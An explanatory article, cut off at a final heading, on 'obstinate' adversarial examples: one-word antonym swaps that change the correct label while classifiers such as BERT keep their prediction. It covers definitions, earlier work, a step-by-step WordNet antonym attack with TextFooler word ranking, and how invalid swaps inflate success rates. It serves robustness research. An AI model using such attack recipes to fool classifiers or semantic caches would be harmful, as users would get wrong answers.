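# Obstinate adversarial examples in NLP: antonym swaps that change the correct label but not the model's prediction

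## What an obstinate adversarial example is

An obstinate adversarial example is a text that someone has edited slightly so that its correct label changes but a classifier's prediction does not. In natural language processing (NLP), the usual way to make one automatically is to replace a single word with its antonym. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) give an example in *Balanced Adversarial Training* using two questions from the website Quora: "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" A classifier trained to spot duplicate questions correctly gave this pair a 92.2% probability of being duplicates. Chen and colleagues then changed "difference" to "sameness" in the first question. That question is now about what the two systems share, so a careful reader would no longer call the pair duplicates, but the classifier's probability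 for "duplicate" rose to 97.6%.

Most research on adversarial examples concerns the opposite kind, in which the model changes its output too easily. Chen and colleagues call these fickle adversarial examples. When "digitized" replaced "digital" in the same first question, the meaning hardly changed, but the classifier switched to "non-duplicate" with 92.3% probability.

### The tasks and the classifiers

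Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. The Quora pair comes from the standard dataset for this task, Quora Question Pairs, which contains more than 400,000 pairs, each labeled duplicate or non-duplicate (Ghaffari, Bahranifard and Akbari, 2025, *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems*).

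The other main task is natural language inference (NLI), in which the classifier must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). In one example from *Balanced Adversarial Training*, the premise is "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts." The hypothesis is a paraphrase in which employers "have continued to operate motor vehicles", and the classifier gave entailment a probability of 99.3%. Replacing "Employers" with "employee" in the hypothesis changed the probability to 99.5%. The correct label is now presumably neutral, because employees may or may not drive even if employers do.

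The classifier in both examples is BERT, a neural network that Google researchers pre-trained on a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning means training such a network further on labelled examples of a single task. The fine-tuned network outputs a probability for each possible label and predicts the most probable one. Chen and colleagues also used RoBERTa, a closely related model that was pre-trained differently. These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but engineers still use the family where speed and cost matter. For instance, *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (2025) reports gains from fine-tuning a newer member, ModernBERT, to recognise duplicate questions.

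The fine-tuned BERT models do well on ordinary test data. Chen and colleagues' models were right on about 84% of NLI examples and 91% of Quora pairs. A user could not tell from these figures that the models have a problem with "sameness".

### What the error costs

Companies that answer questions with a large language model can use paraphrase identification to save money. Because they pay for each answer the model generates, they may keep a semantic cache, which stores past questions and their answers. If a new question means the same as a stored one, the software returns the old answer without running the model again. Ghaffari and colleagues tested their cache on the Quora data because deciding whether to return a stored answer is the same task as deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Their system recognised 92% of the equivalent questions and correctly rejected 85% of the others,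 so roughly 15% of the non-equivalent questions got the answer to a different question. These were mismatches of every sort, not only reversals of meaning.

An antonym version of this error occurred at the payments company PayPal. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system there that lets analysts question company data in plain English. Caches that reuse answers to similar questions usually turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the lists. Rathore and colleagues found that questions differing only in "revenue growth" and "revenue decline" often scored above 0.95 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. A cache relying on that score would give an analyst who asked about the decline a stored answer about the growth, with no sign of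 the error, and they consider such a cache worse than having none.

Their deployed cache therefore runs further checks, including one for reversed polarity. It returned no wrong stored answers on 200 test queries, while the similarity score alone would have returned stored answers to all 146 queries that needed fresh ones. They deliberately filled the test with hard cases, so the result doesn't estimate the error rate in daily traffic. This case differs from the "sameness" pair because the error comes from a threshold on embeddings rather than a fine-tuned classifier's prediction, and because the query is not an attack but an ordinary question from an analyst who wants to know about a decline in revenue.

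### The formal definitions

The original input is *x*, which in the opening example is a pair of questions, and the edited input is *x′*. The classifier *f* predicts the label *f*(*x*). The gold label is the correct label, as a careful human reader would assign it. The labelling oracle *O* is an idealised function that returns the gold label of any input. Since nobody can run *O*, researchers approximate it by asking people, or they choose edits that they expect to have a known effect on the label.

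Chen and colleagues begin with an input that the classifier gets right, so *f*(*x*) = *O*(*x*). Each kind of example then has to meet three conditions:

| | Fickle | Obstinate |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted edit | *x′* is in *S*ₓ, the texts reachable from *x* by synonym swaps | *x′* is in *A*ₓ, the texts reachable from *x* by an antonym swap |
| Prediction | *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) | *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) |
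| Gold label | *O*(*x′*) = *O*(*x*) | *O*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x*) |

In both columns, the classifier is wrong about the edited text, so *f*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x′*). It was right about the original text, where *f*(*x*) = *O*(*x*). The fickle edit changes the prediction but not the gold label, while the obstinate edit changes the gold label but not the prediction. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) takes this inequality as the broadest definition of an adversarial example, covering any input that someone constructs and the classifier gets wrong.

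The classifier must label the original input correctly, because otherwise the other conditions don't guarantee that it gets the changed input wrong. Suppose there are only two labels and the classifier wrongly calls a duplicate pair "non-duplicate". If an antonym then makes the pair a true non-duplicate and the prediction doesn't change, the second and third obstinate conditions hold, but the prediction is now correct.

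The definition also doesn't require any particular level of confidence. The rise from 92.2% to 97.6% makes the "sameness" example more striking, but a fall to 60% would have counted too, because the model would still have predicted "duplicate". Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, use a stricter test and accept an attack only if the model assigns its old answer a higher probability than before the edit. The "sameness" pair would pass this test.

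### Why the edit must be small

The first row of the table restricts which edits count. Tramèr and colleagues explain that without such a limit, an attacker given an image of a handwritten 8 could search the test set for a picture of a different digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8, and present it as the "edited" picture. The attack would succeed because the gold label has changed and the prediction has not, but the attacker would only have found an ordinary misclassification.

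The same trick would work on text if edits were unlimited. BERT misclassifies about 9% of Quora pairs, including some non-duplicates that it labels as duplicates, and any of these could count as an edit of the analog and digital questions. Limiting the edit to one word prevents this and makes the failure more informative, because the classifier's error must be related to that word.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) show in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that, with no limit on the edit, the same misclassified input can be either a fickle or an obstinate example, depending on the starting point. The edited Quora pair, which the classifier wrongly accepts as duplicates, is an obstinate example when the starting point is the "difference" question. Suppose instead that the first question had originally asked about the "similarity" between the systems, and that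 the classifier had correctly rejected that pair. Changing "similarity" to "sameness" would then keep the gold label but flip the prediction, so the identical final text would be a fickle example.

For images, Tramèr and colleagues measure the size of an edit by a distance, such as the number of altered pixels. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Text has no equally natural measure. Chen and colleagues allow one antonym per input but any number of synonyms, so their fickle examples can differ from the original in many more words than their obstinate ones. Tramèr and colleagues also require that the edited input still has some label, which excludes images that people cannot read as any digit. The three conditions for text don't include this requirement. It would sometimes matter, because swapping words mechanically can produce poor English, though a clumsy phrase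 like "What's the sameness between" is still clear enough to label.

### Earlier names for the same failure

The idea is older than the word "obstinate" and has had several names. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) described "overstability" in models that answer questions about a paragraph. They contrasted it with the familiar weakness of image classifiers, which can treat two nearly identical pictures as different. An overstable reading model may instead treat a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881.

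Their attack added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled an answer to the question but was not one. They wrote it by altering words in the question, partly with antonyms from the lexical database WordNet ("domestic" became "foreign"). Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. By the table above, these failures are closer to fickle ones, since the correct answer stayed the same and the models' answers changed. Jia and Liang used "overstability" to describe the cause, a model's inability to tell the added sentence from one that really answers the question.

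*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) applied the term "over-stability" to dialogue models, where it does match the obstinate column. Niu and Bansal distinguished edits that should leave the reply unchanged from edits that should change it. Changing "You need to install Ubuntu" to "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" should change the reply, so a model that replies as before is over-stable. Chen and colleagues later applied this antonym strategy to classifiers.

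In the same year, Jacobsen and colleagues described "excessive invariance" in computer vision. They built images with quite different contents for which a classifier returned exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 of its categories. This is a stricter condition than an unchanged top label, and their definition of an "invariance-based" adversarial example covers both.

A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), calls obstinate examples "invariance-based" and fickle ones "perturbation-based". It describes an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same label for every input. Fickle attacks on this classifier always fail because its prediction never changes, but that also leaves it completely open to obstinate attacks. A researcher who tested only for fickleness would give this useless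 classifier a perfect score.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced "perturbation-based" with "sensitivity-based", while Welbl and colleagues called the obstinate failure "undersensitivity". An early version of *Balanced Adversarial Training* also used "undersensitive", but the paper later switched to "fickle" and "obstinate" to avoid the confusion that the older names caused. "Perturbation-based" is the most confusing of them because both kinds of attack perturb the input.

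### Attack success rate and adversarial training

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which it succeeds. Papers differ in which inputs they count and how they define success. For the antonym attack, Chen and colleagues counted inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly, leaving out neutral NLI examples and non-duplicate question pairs. The attack succeeds if the prediction stays the same after the swap, and it assumes that the gold label has changed. Against BERT with ordinary training, the success rate was about 57% on NLI and 45% on the Quora question pairs.

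Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, counted their image attack as successful whenever more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label, whatever any model predicted. Their success rate was 55% with edits that changed a small number of pixels. Welbl and colleagues searched for altered questions that left BERT's answer unchanged, excluding questions that BERT had predicted were unanswerable. Their success rate was above 60% with a small search and 95% with a larger one. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three attacks.

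Adversarial training is the most common defence. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) describe it as generating adversarial examples during training and having the model learn from them alongside the normal data. This is simple for fickle examples, because the edited text keeps its old label. An antonym swap makes the old label wrong, so Niu and Bansal used their "uninstall" sentences as negative examples, penalising the model if the old reply remained nearly as probable as before. Most adversarial training in NLP has used only fickle examples, and Chen and colleagues found that this can leave a model more vulnerable to antonym swaps than ordinary training does.

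## How an antonym attack is built

An antonym attack is a short search through possible one-word edits. Chen and colleagues start with a trained classifier and a set of labelled sentence pairs, and proceed as follows:

1. Keep the pairs that the classifier labels correctly, leaving out neutral NLI examples and non-duplicate questions, because an antonym may well leave their labels unchanged.
2. Rank the words by importance, meaning how much the classifier's output depends on each of them.
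3. Starting from the top of the ranking, look up a word's antonyms in WordNet.
4. Keep only the antonyms with the same part of speech as the original word.
5. Put one antonym in place of the original word, in one of the two sentences, and change nothing else.
6. Run the classifier on the edited pair.
7. Count a success if the predicted label is the same as before.

In the pair about analog and digital systems, the attacker looks up the noun "difference" in the first question and replaces it with its antonym, the noun "sameness". The attacker can change only one word in one question. Changing "difference" to "sameness" in both questions would make them duplicates again, and the classifier would be right.

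None of the seven steps checks that the gold label has changed.

The seventh step follows from the definition of an obstinate example, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the success rate any further. They don't say whether the attacker tries another word when the first swap fails, or how they count a pair in which no word has a usable antonym. Such pairs exist, since their training method allows for inputs with no valid antonym example, and how they are counted could change the success rate considerably. If a fifth of the pairs had no usable antonym (an invented figure) and these counted as failed attacks, even a classifier that ignored every swap would show a success rate of only 80%. Both points can be checked in the code that Chen and colleagues have released.

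### Ranking the words

The word ranking comes from TextFooler, a synonym attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. This requires the classifier's output probabilities but no access to its internals.

Let *X* be the original text and *Y* the label that the classifier correctly predicts for it. Let *X*₋ᵢ be the same text without its *i*-th word, and let *P*(*Y* | *X*) be the probability that the classifier gives to label *Y* for text *X*. If the classifier still predicts *Y* after the deletion, the importance of the word is the fall in probability:

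*I*ᵢ = *P*(*Y* | *X*) − *P*(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)

If the deletion makes the classifier predict a different label *Z*, the score also includes the rise in the probability of *Z*:

*I*ᵢ = [*P*(*Y* | *X*) − *P*(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] + [*P*(*Z* | *X*₋ᵢ) − *P*(*Z* | *X*)]

Suppose a classifier gives a question pair a 0.92 probability of being duplicates. Removing the word "difference" lowers the probability to 0.80, so that word scores 0.12. Removing "digital" instead lowers it to 0.30 and changes the prediction to "non-duplicate". The formula then adds the 0.62 fall in the probability of "duplicate" to the 0.62 rise in the probability of "non-duplicate", so "digital" scores 1.24. With only two labels, the fall and the rise are always equal, so the formula doubles the score of any word whose removal changes the prediction.

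### What WordNet lists as antonyms

WordNet groups English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms, with one set for each meaning. Most of its links connect meanings, but antonym links connect individual words. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of two antonym pairs, "rise" and "fall", and "ascend" and "descend". Although "rise" and "ascend" share a meaning, most people hesitate when asked whether "rise" and "descend" are antonyms, and WordNet doesn't link them.

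The same distinction applies when programmers use WordNet through NLTK, a Python library for language processing. In NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, requesting the antonyms of a synonym set produces an error. The programmer has to request the antonyms of one word in one sense, as in "good", which returns "bad".

Because the links are so specific, many words have none. Princeton University's *Information in WordNet* explains that adjectives meaning "of or pertaining to" something have no antonyms and that adverbs have them only sometimes. WordNet leaves out function words such as prepositions. In *Computing Lexical Contrast*, Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013) paired the words in "most contrasting word" questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, with their correct answers and found that WordNet listed fewer than 10% of the pairs as antonyms. They warn against concluding that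 WordNet is a poor source of opposites, because contrasting pairs such as "tropical" and "freezing" far outnumber true opposites. Even so, an attacker may find only one or two swaps, or none, in a sentence with several words worth reversing.

The lookup also causes the odd grammar in some attacks. *WNGLOSS* (2006), WordNet's glossary, defines a lemma as the lower-case text of a word, usually in its base form. Looking up "Employers" therefore returns "employee", and the hypothesis becomes "employee have continued to operate motor vehicles", without the plural or the capital letter. The part-of-speech check did not prevent this, presumably because it treats singular and plural nouns alike. Verbs are affected too, so "installed" would become "uninstall". Giving the antonym the original word's ending would fix most of these errors. Without that step, the classifier may be reacting partly to bad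 grammar, which makes the result harder to interpret.

Another kind of error occurs when a word has several senses and the attack picks an antonym for the wrong one. Niu and Bansal, whose dialogue attack also uses antonyms, turned "You have it to be used" into "You refuse it to be used", presumably because one sense of "have" is close to "accept". They also turned "depends on" into "depends off", using an antonym that fits "on" when it describes a light.

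TextFlint, an open-source toolkit for testing language models, tries to avoid this by first predicting which sense the word has in the sentence. Unlike the attack of Chen and colleagues, its antonym swap for NLI accepts only entailment pairs, skips antonyms of more than one word, and never queries the classifier while building the example. It also replaces the original hypothesis with a copy of the premise in which one word is replaced by its antonym, and labels the pair "contradiction" without further checks. A classifier that fails on such a pair has missed the only difference between the two sentences, which is arguably a worse mistake than missing an antonym in a paraphrase.

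### How the synonym attack differs

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, a software framework for attacks on language models, divide every attack into four parts. There is a goal for the model's output, a transformation that proposes edits, a set of constraints on those edits, and a search method. The two attacks that Chen and colleagues use compare like this:

| | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
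|---|---|---|
| Goal | The prediction changes | The prediction stays the same |
| Transformation | Swap a word for a near neighbour in a word embedding | Swap a word for a WordNet antonym |
| Constraints | Same part of speech; similar sentence meaning; any number of words | Same part of speech; one word |
| Search | Most important words first, adding swaps until the prediction changes | Most important words first, one swap only |

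The synonym attack follows TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues. For the most important word, they collect up to 50 replacements whose embeddings are close to the original word's. They drop those with the wrong part of speech, then those that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much, as measured by a separate sentence-embedding model. They run the classifier on each remaining version. If any of them changes the prediction, they choose the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise they keep the swap that lowers the classifier's confidence the most and go on to the next word.

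The swaps accumulate, so the attacker can keep changing words to lower the classifier's confidence, in principle until every word is different. TextFooler needed to change only about 15% of the words when attacking BERT on MultiNLI, the NLI dataset that Chen and colleagues also use. The attacked texts averaged 11 words, so this is between one and two words per text. BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6%, after an average of 78 queries per example.

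The synonym attacker also assumes that the gold label has stayed the same, which is not always true. Chen and colleagues point out that "the whole race of human kind" does not mean the same as "the whole competition of human kind". Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and attacked texts, 100 from each of two datasets. The labels agreed for 92% of the movie reviews and 85% of the NLI examples, so the assumption usually holds but may not hold for any given example.

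### Why keeping a prediction takes no effort

A synonym attacker has to find an edit that the classifier handles badly, and the classifier handles most edits well. An antonym attacker wants the prediction to stay the same, as it usually does when a single word changes. Leaving the text unchanged would always keep the prediction, and replacing a word irrelevant to the question would nearly always keep it.

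Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that predictions are often stable when words are replaced. Their synonym attack could change any number of words and chose them to disrupt the prediction as much as possible, but it changed an ordinarily trained BERT model's prediction on only about 37% of NLI inputs. An attacker who only needs the prediction to stay the same therefore hardly needs a search. Optimisation becomes useful only under a stricter test, such as Welbl and colleagues' requirement that the old answer become more probable than before.

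The hard part is changing the gold label. For images, people usually have to judge whether the edited picture now shows something else. Chen and colleagues could automate the attack because a dictionary of antonyms supplies edits that are likely to reverse the meaning. The attack's quality therefore depends far more on the third and fifth steps, which choose the edit, than on what the attacker learns by querying the model.

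### Whether the ranking helps

Ranking words by importance is essential to the synonym attack. Jin and colleagues tested this by changing the same share of words but choosing them at random. BERT's accuracy on NLI examples from the SNLI dataset was 59.2% with random choice and 4.0% when they attacked the most important words first. On movie reviews, it was 68.3% with random choice and 11.5% with ranking.

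That reason for ranking words by importance does not apply to an antonym attack. A high score means that the classifier's prediction depends heavily on the word, so replacing the word with its antonym is more likely to change the prediction, which makes the attack fail. If the attacker only needed to keep the prediction the same, it would be better to start with the lowest-ranked words.

The argument for swapping the highest-scoring words first is that they are more likely to decide the gold label. An attacker who began with the lowest-scoring words would collect many swaps that the classifier ignored because they didn't affect the correct answer. Starting with the highest-scoring words makes success harder but more meaningful. However, the score measures how much a word matters to the classifier, not to a careful reader. If the classifier ignores "difference", the word gets a low score,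 even though swapping it would expose the weakness.

The score also measures the effect of deleting a word, which may differ from the effect of reversing it. Deleting "difference" leaves a broken question and may well lower the classifier's confidence, but replacing it with "sameness" raised the confidence. A word can therefore rank high and still be easy to reverse without changing the classifier's prediction.

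The ranking could affect the success rate a lot if the attacker tries only the first candidate. If the attacker tries every available antonym until one succeeds, the ranking makes no difference to the rate, because each swap starts from the original text and the set of candidates is the same in any order. The ranking then only determines which successful swap is found first. Chen and colleagues do not report a version without the ranking, so its actual effect is unknown. For a pair of questions with 20 words in total, the ranking takes 20 extra queries, while testing the antonyms themselves may take two or three.

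### What happens when the attacker tries several swaps

Suppose that each swap leaves the prediction unchanged with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* swaps change the prediction is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one leaves it unchanged is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* were 0.4, an invented value, an attack that tries one swap would succeed 40% of the time, one that tries two 64%, three 78%, and five 92%, even though the classifier is equally good in all four cases. The real gain is probably smaller because the swaps are not independent. A classifier that is very confident about a sentence pair will tend to keep its prediction after every swap, while one with low confidence may change it after all of them.

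TextAttack's documentation similarly warns that when any two attacks work under different constraints, a higher success rate may only mean that one had more edits to choose from. The synonym attacks above may be an example. TextFooler overturned about 89% of BERT's correct predictions on MultiNLI, against 37% for the version that Chen and colleagues ran on the same dataset. Their version used different word embeddings and required closer synonyms (a cosine similarity of 0.8 rather than 0.7), but the models and test examples also differed, so the choice of synonyms may not explain the whole gap.

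Repeated attempts are a bigger problem for the antonym attack because it doesn't check whether a swap changes the gold label. An attacker who keeps trying swaps until one leaves the prediction unchanged will tend to pick swaps that don't change the gold label, where the classifier is right to keep its prediction. In another invented case, half of the available swaps change the gold label, and the classifier keeps its prediction on 40% of those and 90% of the rest. A randomly chosen swap then "succeeds" 65% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9), but only 31% of these successes are real obstinate examples. Three independent attempts raise the reported success rate to 96%, but the share of real examples stays at 31%.

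A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of swaps the attacker could try and the share of successful swaps that people agree changed the label.

### The dialogue version of 2018

Niu and Bansal built their antonym test four years earlier, for models that reply in conversations. They used the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, which contains about a million technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. In each utterance, they replaced the first verb, adjective or adverb that had an antonym, changing "install" to "uninstall", for example. More than one word could therefore change in a conversation. They chose the words without consulting the model, so they did no ranking and made no second attempts that could inflate the results.

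They also ran a negation test, in which they negated the first verb of each utterance. For example, "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee", and a model that still offers to bring coffee has failed the test. Chen and colleagues later tested classifiers by both adding and removing negations, so that "I am not going" became "I am going".

A dialogue model has no label to keep or change, so Niu and Bansal needed another measure of success. They scored each reply by its technical content, comparing it with the reply that a person had given in the original chat. One F1 score covers activities, which are technical verbs such as "download", and another covers entities, which are technical nouns such as "root". They tested two models, VHRED and Reranking-RL, which were among the strongest for this task at the time:

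| | VHRED: activity, entity F1 | Reranking-RL: activity, entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 5.94, 3.52 | 5.67, 3.73 |
| Antonym | 5.85, 3.56 | 5.68, 3.70 |
| Negation | 6.06, 3.42 | 5.61, 3.79 |

None of the score changes from normal input is statistically significant. Here that means the model has failed, although scoring equally well on altered and normal input is usually a sign of robustness. The human reply used for scoring answers the original message, so when "install" becomes "uninstall", a good reply should no longer resemble it and the score should fall. Niu and Bansal argue that even when the altered message makes no sense as a request, the model should respond differently, for example by saying that it cannot help.

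The scores are very low on a scale that goes up to 100, but they still had room to fall. When Niu and Bansal had a neural network paraphrase the messages, which should have made little difference to the replies, VHRED's scores dropped to 4.25 and 2.48. Rewording the messages thus affected the model more than reversing their meaning did.

An average over many chats can hide changes in individual replies, and the replies did change. Niu and Bansal compared the replies before and after each edit by the similarity of their embeddings, where identical replies would score 1. For VHRED, the similarity was 0.66 after the antonym swap, so the model was not just repeating itself. But the replies changed more, with a similarity of 0.58, after a milder form of paraphrasing that replaced words and phrases with equivalents and should have left the replies much the same. Some replies were identical word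 for word. When "suggest you reinstall grub" (grub is the program that starts the operating system) became "suggest you don't reinstall grub", VHRED answered both with a reply about wanting to install Ubuntu on a Windows XP partition.

On a second task, Niu and Bansal decided that an antonym test would be pointless. In this task, two copies of a model called DynoNet exchange messages to find the one entry their private databases share. Niu and Bansal replaced every word in the messages, except the names of database items, with random words. The models found the shared entry 95% of the time, compared with 94% with the real messages. Since DynoNet ignored everything but the names, replacing any other word with its antonym could not have made a difference.

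## When an antonym changes the correct label

The antonym attack assumes that every swap changes the correct label, so that *O*(*x′*) differs from *O*(*x*). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail. They argue that antonym swaps change the meaning of a text "most of the time", and they chose tasks and classes where changing the meaning seemed likely to change the label. But they report no human check of the swapped examples and no figure for how often the assumption holds.

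The labels of the original examples have much better support than those of the swapped ones. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) collected five labels for each MultiNLI test pair and took the majority as the gold label. People sometimes disagree even about unedited text. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, which introduced the SNLI dataset, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) found no majority for about 2% of the pairs they checked. Nobody has voted on the swapped pairs, so the only evidence that a pair's label has changed is a dictionary link between two words.

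### Three kinds of antonym

How swapping a word for its antonym affects the truth of a sentence depends on the type of antonym. Complementary antonyms, such as "dead" and "alive", have nothing in between. Gradable antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", describe opposite ends of a scale. Converses, such as "buy" and "sell" or "employer" and "employee", describe the same relation from different sides.

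| Kind | Sentence and its swap | Can both be true? | Can both be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | "The switch is on" / "The switch is off" | No | No |
| Gradable | "The soup is hot" / "The soup is cold" | No | Yes, if it is lukewarm |
| Converse | "Ann bought a car" / "Ann sold a car" | Yes | Yes |

De Clercq and Vanden Wyngaerd (2018) discuss the gradable pair "tall" and "short". Many people are neither, so "Sam is tall" and "Sam is short" can both be false, though they cannot both be true. Linguists call such sentences contraries and reserve "contradictory" for pairs in which exactly one sentence must be true. Something can also be neither hot nor cold, so "not hot" does not mean "cold".

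With converses, the order of the nouns also matters. "Ann is Ben's employer" means the same as "Ben is Ann's employee" only because the names have changed places. The antonym attack changes the word but doesn't move the names, so the new sentence describes a different situation, which may or may not also be true. The swap of "Employers" for "employee" in Chen and colleagues' example is of this kind.

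Suppose a premise entails a hypothesis, and the attacker replaces a word in the hypothesis's main claim with its antonym. If the antonym is complementary or gradable, the new hypothesis cannot be true if the old one is, so the correct label changes from entailment to contradiction. A converse often changes it to neutral instead.

An antonym swap is less reliable at changing the label when the pair starts as a contradiction. The premise "The soup is lukewarm" contradicts both "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold", so swapping "hot" for "cold" doesn't change the label. Complementary antonyms can't cause this problem, because a premise that rules out "The switch is on" entails "The switch is off". Chen and colleagues attack contradictions as well as entailments. TextFlint avoids the problem by applying its antonym swap only to entailments.

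A careful reader might still call two questions duplicates when they differ only by an antonym. "How long is the Nile?" and "How short is the Nile?" ask for the same number, although the second sounds odd. "Is the train faster than the bus?" and "Is the train slower than the bus?" are opposites, but an answer to one nearly always answers the other.

### Swaps that leave the label unchanged

An antonym swap most obviously fails to change the label when the swapped word doesn't matter to the task. Chen and colleagues give the example of a premise, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", paired with a hypothesis that recommends outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" makes the premise strange, but it still recommends going out, so the label is still entailment.

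Swapping more words for their antonyms does not necessarily change the correct label. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) used antonyms to attack models that score how similar two texts are in meaning. Morris required at least three swaps per text to be confident that the meaning had changed. In one film review, the attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old". The first two swaps partly cancel, since a film that pleases people who love loud pop songs may well displease people who hate them. The review also still ends with science fiction fans who "will stomp away in disgust". It is still a negative review, so the sentiment classifier's unchanged prediction was correct.

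The argument of Chen and colleagues is weak here because their claim is about meaning, and a change in meaning changes the correct label only in some tasks. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) notes that the same edit can change the label in one task and preserve it in another. Changing "I love pizza" to "I hate pizza" reverses the sentiment, but a topic classifier should still label both as food. *TextFlint* (2021) recommends antonym swaps as label-preserving edits for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, because the grammar of the sentence stays the same.

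WordNet sometimes supplies an antonym for the wrong sense of a word, and swapping it in can also leave the correct label unchanged. For example, "The suitcase is light enough to carry" might become "The suitcase is dark enough to carry". A reader would probably still infer that someone can carry the suitcase, so a hypothesis that says so would keep its label. In one of Morris's examples, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down", which ordinarily means that they are resigning or withdrawing.

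Negation and quantifiers can also keep an antonym swap from changing the correct label. The premise "The soup is lukewarm" entails both "The soup is not hot" and "The soup is not cold". Quantifiers can have this effect even with complementary antonyms such as "on" and "off". If half of the lights are on, then "Some of the lights are on" and "Some of the lights are off" are both true. With "all" in place of "some", the two sentences could not both be true.

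Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found the same difference between "not hot" and "cold" after asking a language model to add negations to product reviews without changing the meaning or the strength of the opinion. One rewrite turned "one-of-a-kind" into "not ordinary", which is much weaker praise. Two other language models each read the same 25 rewrites with added negations, all of which had passed an automatic quality filter, and marked about a quarter as wrong, mostly because of weak negated antonyms like "not ordinary".

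Finally, the swap may produce a sentence with no clear label. *AEON* (2022), a paper on checking machine-made test sentences, describes an edit whose unnatural wording confused readers and turned a positive sentence into a negative one. But odd sentences are often still usable. In *MERGE* (2025), which tests NLI models on pairs with replaced words, one premise reads "A man driving while at a restaurant", and the hypothesis adds that he is eating. In the annotation, this pair scores 5, the maximum, for keeping its original neutral label, and 4 for fluency. Whether several readers independently give an example the same label is therefore a better test for keeping it than whether it sounds strange.

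### How invalid swaps distort the success rate

The attack's reported success rate counts every unchanged prediction as a success, including those where the swap did not change the correct label and the classifier was therefore right.

Let *v* be the share of swaps that change the gold label. Let *m* be the share of those swaps after which the classifier keeps its old answer, which is the true obstinacy rate. Let *c* be the share of the other swaps after which it keeps its answer, this time rightly. The observed success rate *r* mixes the two:

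*r* = *vm* + (1 − *v*)*c*

Solving for the true rate gives

*m* = [*r* − (1 − *v*)*c*] / *v*

Chen and colleagues found that BERT kept its prediction on about 57% of attacked NLI pairs. Suppose that 80% of the swaps changed the label and that BERT kept its prediction on 90% of the rest (both numbers are invented for illustration). The true success rate, counting only swaps that changed the label, is then (0.57 − 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.8, or about 0.49. Out of 100 attacked pairs, 57 would be counted as successes, but only 39 would be real. The other 18 would be correct answers, because the label had not changed.

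The result depends heavily on *v*. With *c* still at 0.9:

| Share of swaps that change the label (*v*) | True obstinacy rate (*m*) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 |

Even the lowest of these would be a serious weakness, so invalid swaps are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though they could account for more than half of it.

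The correction lowers the rate only if *c* is greater than *r*, which is probably true because most predictions stay the same after a small edit that shouldn't matter. But a classifier might also change its prediction because of an antonym that a careful reader would ignore, which would make *c* smaller. If *v* is 0.8, the true rate is 0.46 when *c* is 1 and 0.57 when *c* is 0.57.

Comparisons between two classifiers are affected too. If both face the same swaps, the difference between their observed rates is

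*r*₂ − *r*₁ = *v*(*m*₂ − *m*₁) + (1 − *v*)(*c*₂ − *c*₁)

In the example above, *c* can rise by at most 0.1, which would raise the success rate by only two percentage points. A larger increase would have to come from real obstinacy. A decrease is harder to interpret, because a classifier that changed its answer after every antonym would have a success rate of zero but would be wrong about every invalid swap. The attack also ranks words separately for each classifier, so the swaps may differ between classifiers.

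The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample of the swapped pairs. If 80% of 200 pairs were valid, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Researchers could then discard the pairs with no clear label and compute *m* from the valid ones, without the formula.

### What people found when they checked synonym swaps

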